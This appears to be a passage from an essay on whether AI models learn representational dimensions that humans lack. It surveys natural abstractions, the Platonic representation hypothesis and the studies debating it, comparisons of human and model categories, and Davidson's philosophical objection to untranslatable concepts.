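The classifier test should come first because it needs no human learners. If a classifier fails when trained on the 50 examples used in the lessons but succeeds with 5,000, the lessons are too short to teach anyone the concept. If it fails even with 5,000, the feature may be an artefact or depend on something the examples leave out.

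Only the last two reasons concern human limits, and only the last would show that people lack the dimension in the strict sense.

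## Whether to expect such dimensions at all

The rarer such dimensions are, the more evidence is needed to accept a claimed one. Suppose a set of tests passes 80% of the features that match no human concept and mistakenly passes 5% of the rest. If one in ten of 10,000 candidates is genuine, the tests pass 800 genuine ones and 450 false ones, so 64% of the passes are real. If only one in 1,000 is genuine, the tests pass 8 genuine ones and about 500 false ones, so fewer than 2% are real.

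Nobody knows what proportion of a model's representational dimensions humans lack. Two hypotheses suggest that it is low, because they predict that different minds will arrive at much the same concepts.

### Natural abstractions

The natural abstraction hypothesis comes from the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth and has three parts. The first is that for most physical systems, a short summary captures everything that matters at a distance. The second is that people's everyday concepts are such summaries, and the third is that many different kinds of mind will learn roughly the same ones. A gas illustrates the first part. Collisions between its molecules quickly scramble the details of their motion, so anyone who wants to predict what the gas will do elsewhere needs little more than its temperature, volume and quantity.

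Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, worked out when one agent's concepts are guaranteed to translate into another's. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables. Alice's variable Λ is "natural" if it meets two conditions:

mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

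redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Mediation means that Λ accounts for everything the two parts have in common. Redundancy means that Alice could work out Λ from either part alone. Temperature approximately meets both conditions for two separate regions of a gas.

The theorem assumes that Bob's variable also accounts for everything the two parts have in common. Alice can read Λ from either part, so Λ is one of those things, and Bob's variable must therefore determine it. Wentworth and Lorell also proved that only natural variables have this guarantee.

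A variation on one of their examples shows a limit of the guarantee. One observer describes a bent coin by its exact bias, and another only by which side comes up more often in 1,000 flips. Knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty, on average, about the second observer's answer, compared with 1 bit for two equally likely options. But "mostly heads" does not reveal whether the bias is 60% or 90%, so the second observer lacks a concept that the first has. The theorem does not rule this out, because "mostly heads" does not account for everything that two batches of flips have in common.

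People may be in the second observer's position relative to a model. If the model predicts something better than they can, their predictions differ and the guarantee no longer applies. An unfamiliar dimension is also most likely in those cases. Wentworth and Lorell add that natural variables do not always exist. Even where one does, the rule for translating it might be far too long for a person to use.

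One argument that concepts converge is that babies learn words from a handful of examples and that neural networks contain many features people can interpret. This is good evidence of a large overlap between human and model concepts, but it doesn't show how much lies outside that overlap.

*An ontology of representations limits of universality* objects that all the data came through human instruments and choices. Satellite images, medical scans and protein structures show the world as people decided to measure it, so models may be converging on human ways of measuring rather than on reality. If the objection is right, today's models should share many human concepts, but models trained on other kinds of data might not.

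### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever their design and whether they learn from pictures or text. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. They suggest three causes:

- **More tasks.** Fewer representations can solve many tasks than can solve a few.
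- **More capacity.** A larger model is more likely to find the best representation, if there is one.
- **Simplicity.** Networks tend towards simple solutions, and larger ones may do so more strongly.

They also describe an idealised case in which convergence is certain. A network learns to tell whether two observations, a and b, occurred close together in time. With enough data, the similarity between its representations of them approaches:

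similarity(a, b) = log [P(a, b) ÷ (P(a) · P(b))] + constant

If a and b occur together four times as often as they would by chance, the first term is log 4, or about 1.4. Suppose that every event in the world has exactly one picture and one caption. Pictures then occur together at the same rates as their captions, so a network trained on pictures and one trained on captions end up with the same similarities. The argument fails if pictures contain information that captions leave out, and Huh and colleagues accept that models with fundamentally different information cannot converge fully. In a preliminary test, more detailed captions brought language models closer to vision models.

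Their main measure of agreement is the share of an item's nearest neighbours, the items represented as most similar to it, that two models have in common. Among 78 vision models, those that performed better on a range of tasks agreed more with one another. Language models that were better at predicting text also agreed more with vision models about Wikipedia pictures and their captions. The highest score between a language model and a vision model was 0.16 out of 1. That is well above the 0.01 or so expected by chance with ten neighbours and 1,024 items, but the models still disagreed about more than eight neighbours in ten.

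Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some of the apparent convergence between models came from the measurements. Several similarity scores rise when a model has more activations per layer, even if the two models have nothing in common. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, which gives deeper models more chances to match by luck. As a null control for both effects, the team shuffled the pairing between pictures and captions, repeated the whole analysis and counted only agreement above the level that shuffling produced.

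They tested 204 pairs of vision and language models, and calculated how strongly each similarity score was correlated with the language model's ability:

| Measure | What it compares | Correlation before correction | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Overall pattern of similarities | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | Overall shape | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Which items are close together | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

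Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are converging on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them or the overall structure. They describe the wider convergence as largely gone, although correlations of 0.39 and 0.45 are not zero. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise notes that performance is linked to similarity only on the nearest-neighbour measure.

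You, Jang and colleagues (2026) reply in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that this comparison changed two things at once. The nearest-neighbour measure is local and ignores distances, while the others are global and depend on them. They therefore built a global measure that ignores distances. For each model, they found the shortest set of links that connects every item into one network, then counted how many links two models shared. More capable models generally agreed more on this measure too, even after the same correction.

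Agreement weakened when the team also required the shared links to have similar lengths. A link whose length differs by 10% between two models scores 0.91 at the most tolerant setting reported, but less than 0.0001 at the middle one. Failing the stricter tests therefore rules out only very close agreement on distances.

Other evidence comes from mapping one model's representations to another's. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) studied models that predict how an environment will change. For several pairs of good models, a simple mapping preserved the ability to plan, though the models' designs limited how far they converged.

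A high similarity score still doesn't establish what the models represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures based on correlation cannot solve what philosophers call the disjunction problem. A mental state that responds to horses and also to cows at dusk might represent horses and sometimes mistake cows for them, or it might correctly represent "horse or cow at dusk". The same ambiguity remains when two models respond alike.

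### From agreement between models to agreement with people

Even if all models converge, they could share a dimension that people lack. The Platonic hypothesis gives a reason to expect this. If capable models approach a full statistical model of reality, they should keep every pattern that helps prediction, including patterns that human senses and memory miss. Convergence would make such dimensions easier to confirm, because a researcher would find the same one in several models.

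The conclusion that models will share human concepts depends on the assumption that people are converging on the same representation as the models. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) treats this as an assumption to test. Huh and colleagues cite evidence for it, including similarities between networks and brains. They also show that networks trained on text arrange colours much as people perceive them, and that a similar arrangement emerges from which colours occur together in photographs.

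The colour result is striking, but people wrote the text, and ordinary colour cameras record red, green and blue because human eyes have three cone types. Neither source would show the ultraviolet patterns on a flower. Similarity scores also can't reveal a dimension that humans lack if the test items don't vary along it. For example, a person and a bee would seem to agree well about how similar flowers are if none of the flowers reflected ultraviolet.

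*Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) compared models with people using ratings of words on ten dimensions of meaning. Larger models were more similar to people, but size explained only about 16% of the variation in overall similarity, and the improvement varied by dimension. The dimension that stood out most from the others was animacy (whether something is alive) in the models and space in people. All ten dimensions were human ones chosen in advance, so the study could not have found a dimension that only the models use.

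Huh and colleagues also caution that models may resemble us because researchers often try to build systems that reason like people, even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. They expect less convergence from systems built for one narrow purpose. AlphaZero and protein models are such systems, so they are better places to look for unfamiliar dimensions than a general chatbot.

### Reasons to expect differences

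Models and people differ in their inputs, what they are trained or evolved to do, and how much they can keep track of. A language model receives tokens instead of sounds or letters, and its pretraining rewards predicting the next token.

These differences could affect even familiar categories. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared people with more than 40 language models, ranging from 300 million to 72 billion parameters. The human data came from three classic psychology studies, published between 1973 and 1978, which covered 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture and birds, and included ratings of how typical each item was. The researchers automatically grouped each model's representations of the items and scored how well the groups matched the human categories, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

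The average score was about 0.45 for the input representations and about 0.55 at each model's best layer, so the models had learned much of the human grouping. They did much worse on typicality. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, so the team tested whether a model represents "robin" as closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. For most models, the correlation with human ratings was below 0.2.

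Model size did not explain the scores. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60 on the categories, matching or beating models 100 times larger. This does not fit well with the idea that larger models come closer to human concepts, though BERT also had a different design and training task.

Shani and colleagues then asked how efficiently each set of categories compresses the items. They added two costs, where lower is better:

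cost = information that the category gives about the item + average squared distance from the category's centre

Eight items in two groups of four have an information penalty of 1 bit, because knowing an item's group halves the possibilities from eight to four. Eight groups of one have an information penalty of 3 bits but no distance penalty. The models' groups had lower total penalties than the human categories at every number of groups tested. The team concludes that models favour compression, while people keep less efficient categories that support flexible reasoning.

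However, the comparison favours the models because the grouping method minimises squared distances between representations, and the score penalises those same distances. Human categories were not designed to fit a model's representations, so they were almost bound to do worse. The typicality result is better evidence of a difference, although a model might store typicality in a way that distances between words don't capture. Both results concern familiar categories such as birds and furniture, so they suggest that models often have dimensions close to ours but not identical, not that they have dimensions unrelated to ours.

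In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) examines the common argument that networks must have learned certain human concepts because people use those concepts to do tasks that networks can now do. He replies that a task usually has several solutions. A network that separates sweaters from shoes could use overall shape, or cues that people also use, such as shoelaces. It could also use a texture that is typical of sweaters but that people ignore, or an accident of the data, such as the background.

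Networks probably use all of these. Researchers can reuse parts of a trained network for new tasks, which would not work if the network had learned only accidents of the data. Adversarial examples suggest that networks also use some reliable patterns that people do not. Freiesleben speculates that most concepts useful for prediction are unfamiliar to us. That is hard to check without a way to count concepts, but he is right on his main point that good performance doesn't show that a network has human concepts.

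He is also sceptical of evidence that single units stand for human concepts. In one well-known study of vision networks, a unit counted as a match if the image regions that activated it overlapped the labelled regions by as little as 4%. Even the best examples shown overlapped by only about 30%.

A difference in capacity is easiest to see in science. A reader commenting on *The plan 2025 update*, a progress report on natural abstractions, points out that nobody can explain intuitively why methanol freezes at −98°C and not −96°C. Too many interactions between molecules matter at once, so chemists measure the freezing point or simulate it. Another reader replies that rules of thumb might explain why it is −98°C and not −108°C. A model that could track more interactions might have a useful summary that is more detailed than a rule of thumb and simpler than a full simulation, but too complicated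 for people to remember.

These arguments make some kinds of dimension more likely than others. Image networks are fairly likely to use fine textures that people barely notice, because experiments have already found similar patterns. Language models are also likely to have features that almost match a human concept. A feature that follows a stable pattern in human writing but fits no short description would be more surprising, because people produced the writing and models learn so many of their categories from it. Claims to have found such a feature therefore need the strictest controls.

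### Davidson's objection

Some philosophers doubt that the idea of a completely alien way of thinking makes sense. They argue against a view associated with Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend, who argued that terms in one scientific theory may have no exact equivalent in another. A standard example is mass, which is the same for every observer in Newton's physics, while "relativistic mass" depends on the object's speed relative to the observer.

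Donald Davidson attacked the general idea in his 1974 paper "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme". He argued that people who believe in different conceptual schemes describe them as either organising the world or fitting it. A scheme can only organise something that has parts, such as objects and events, and a language that deals with those is already much like ours. A scheme fits the world if its sentences are mostly true, so an alien scheme would be a mostly true language that we could never translate.

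Davidson held that we cannot make sense of a language that is true but untranslatable, because we understand truth in another language through translation. To explain what makes the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" true, an English speaker says that it is true if and only if snow is white. Without any translation, we have no grounds for calling a set of noises true, or even for calling it a language.

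The argument bears on cases where people can tell the inputs apart but have no concept that groups them as the model does. It doesn't weaken claims that people lack a dimension in the strict sense. Nobody can see ultraviolet as a bee does, for example, but physicists can describe it in plain English and measure it. It also doesn't weaken claims about unfamiliar combinations of familiar concepts, which are translatable by definition.

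Even there, it rules out only the extreme version, in which nobody can interpret any of a network's features or outputs. We would then have little reason to credit the network with concepts at all. Networks with random weights are a practical example, since their features can look strange too. But researchers who study a working language model understand most of what it writes and can label many of its features, so they need only claim that translation fails in a few places.

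Davidson also rejected partial failure, for a different reason. Ketches and yawls are both two-masted boats, but they differ in where the smaller mast stands. Suppose a ketch sails past and your friend admires the "yawl". He may use the word differently, or he may have misjudged the position of the mast. To interpret him at all, you have to assume that most of his beliefs are true and then decide which explanation makes better sense of the rest. Davidson argued that this process can't clearly establish that two people differ in their concepts rather than their beliefs.

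The same ambiguity affects features. The vision network's "animal" dimension, which scored cages and mesh highly, might be a poor detector of animals or a good detector of something else. Either way, the claim that people lack a concept for it depends on whether any description people can use predicts its activations on new inputs, which experiments can test. Even if the dimension is a poor animal detector, the label "animal" doesn't predict which cages and animals it gets wrong. Researchers can also gather more evidence than your friend's companion can, because they can change the input one property at a time and remove the feature to see what happens.

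Davidson thought that differences become clearer as the background of agreement grows. Biologists relied on such a background when they studied animal senses. Von Frisch could interpret a bee's choice of card because he already understood that it wanted sugar and would return to where it had found some. This let him notice one ability he could not explain, without having to understand everything about the bee or suppose that its whole way of perceiving was beyond him.

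Translation can also partly succeed. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (Grindrod, 2026) describes a view on which a word has the same meaning in two models to the extent that it has the same nearest neighbours in both. On this view, a feature could match a human concept in most of its relations and differ in a few, as the claim of partial failure requires.

### Lacking a concept and being unable to acquire it

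Freiesleben counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. By this definition, the set of human concepts changes over time. "Smartphone" was not a human concept a century ago, and people who lived 100,000 years ago probably had rich concepts for hunting that nobody understands today. A researcher who learns to use an unfamiliar feature and explains it to a colleague also makes it a human concept, so it is no longer one that humans lack.

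Being unable to acquire a concept is a much stronger condition, and an initial failure is poor evidence for it. In 1688 William Molyneux asked whether a person born blind who gained sight could recognise by eye the shapes he knew by touch. Huh and colleagues cite research which found that children who gained sight after being blind from birth could quickly learn to do this. The children had the capacity to learn from visual input but had lacked the input.

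The AlphaZero researchers believe that humans can grasp the chess knowledge they found, and the grandmasters' improvement gives some support for this. But before teaching the grandmasters, the researchers discarded every candidate concept that a student network failed to learn, so the experiment provides no evidence about whether a grandmaster could have learned the discarded concepts.
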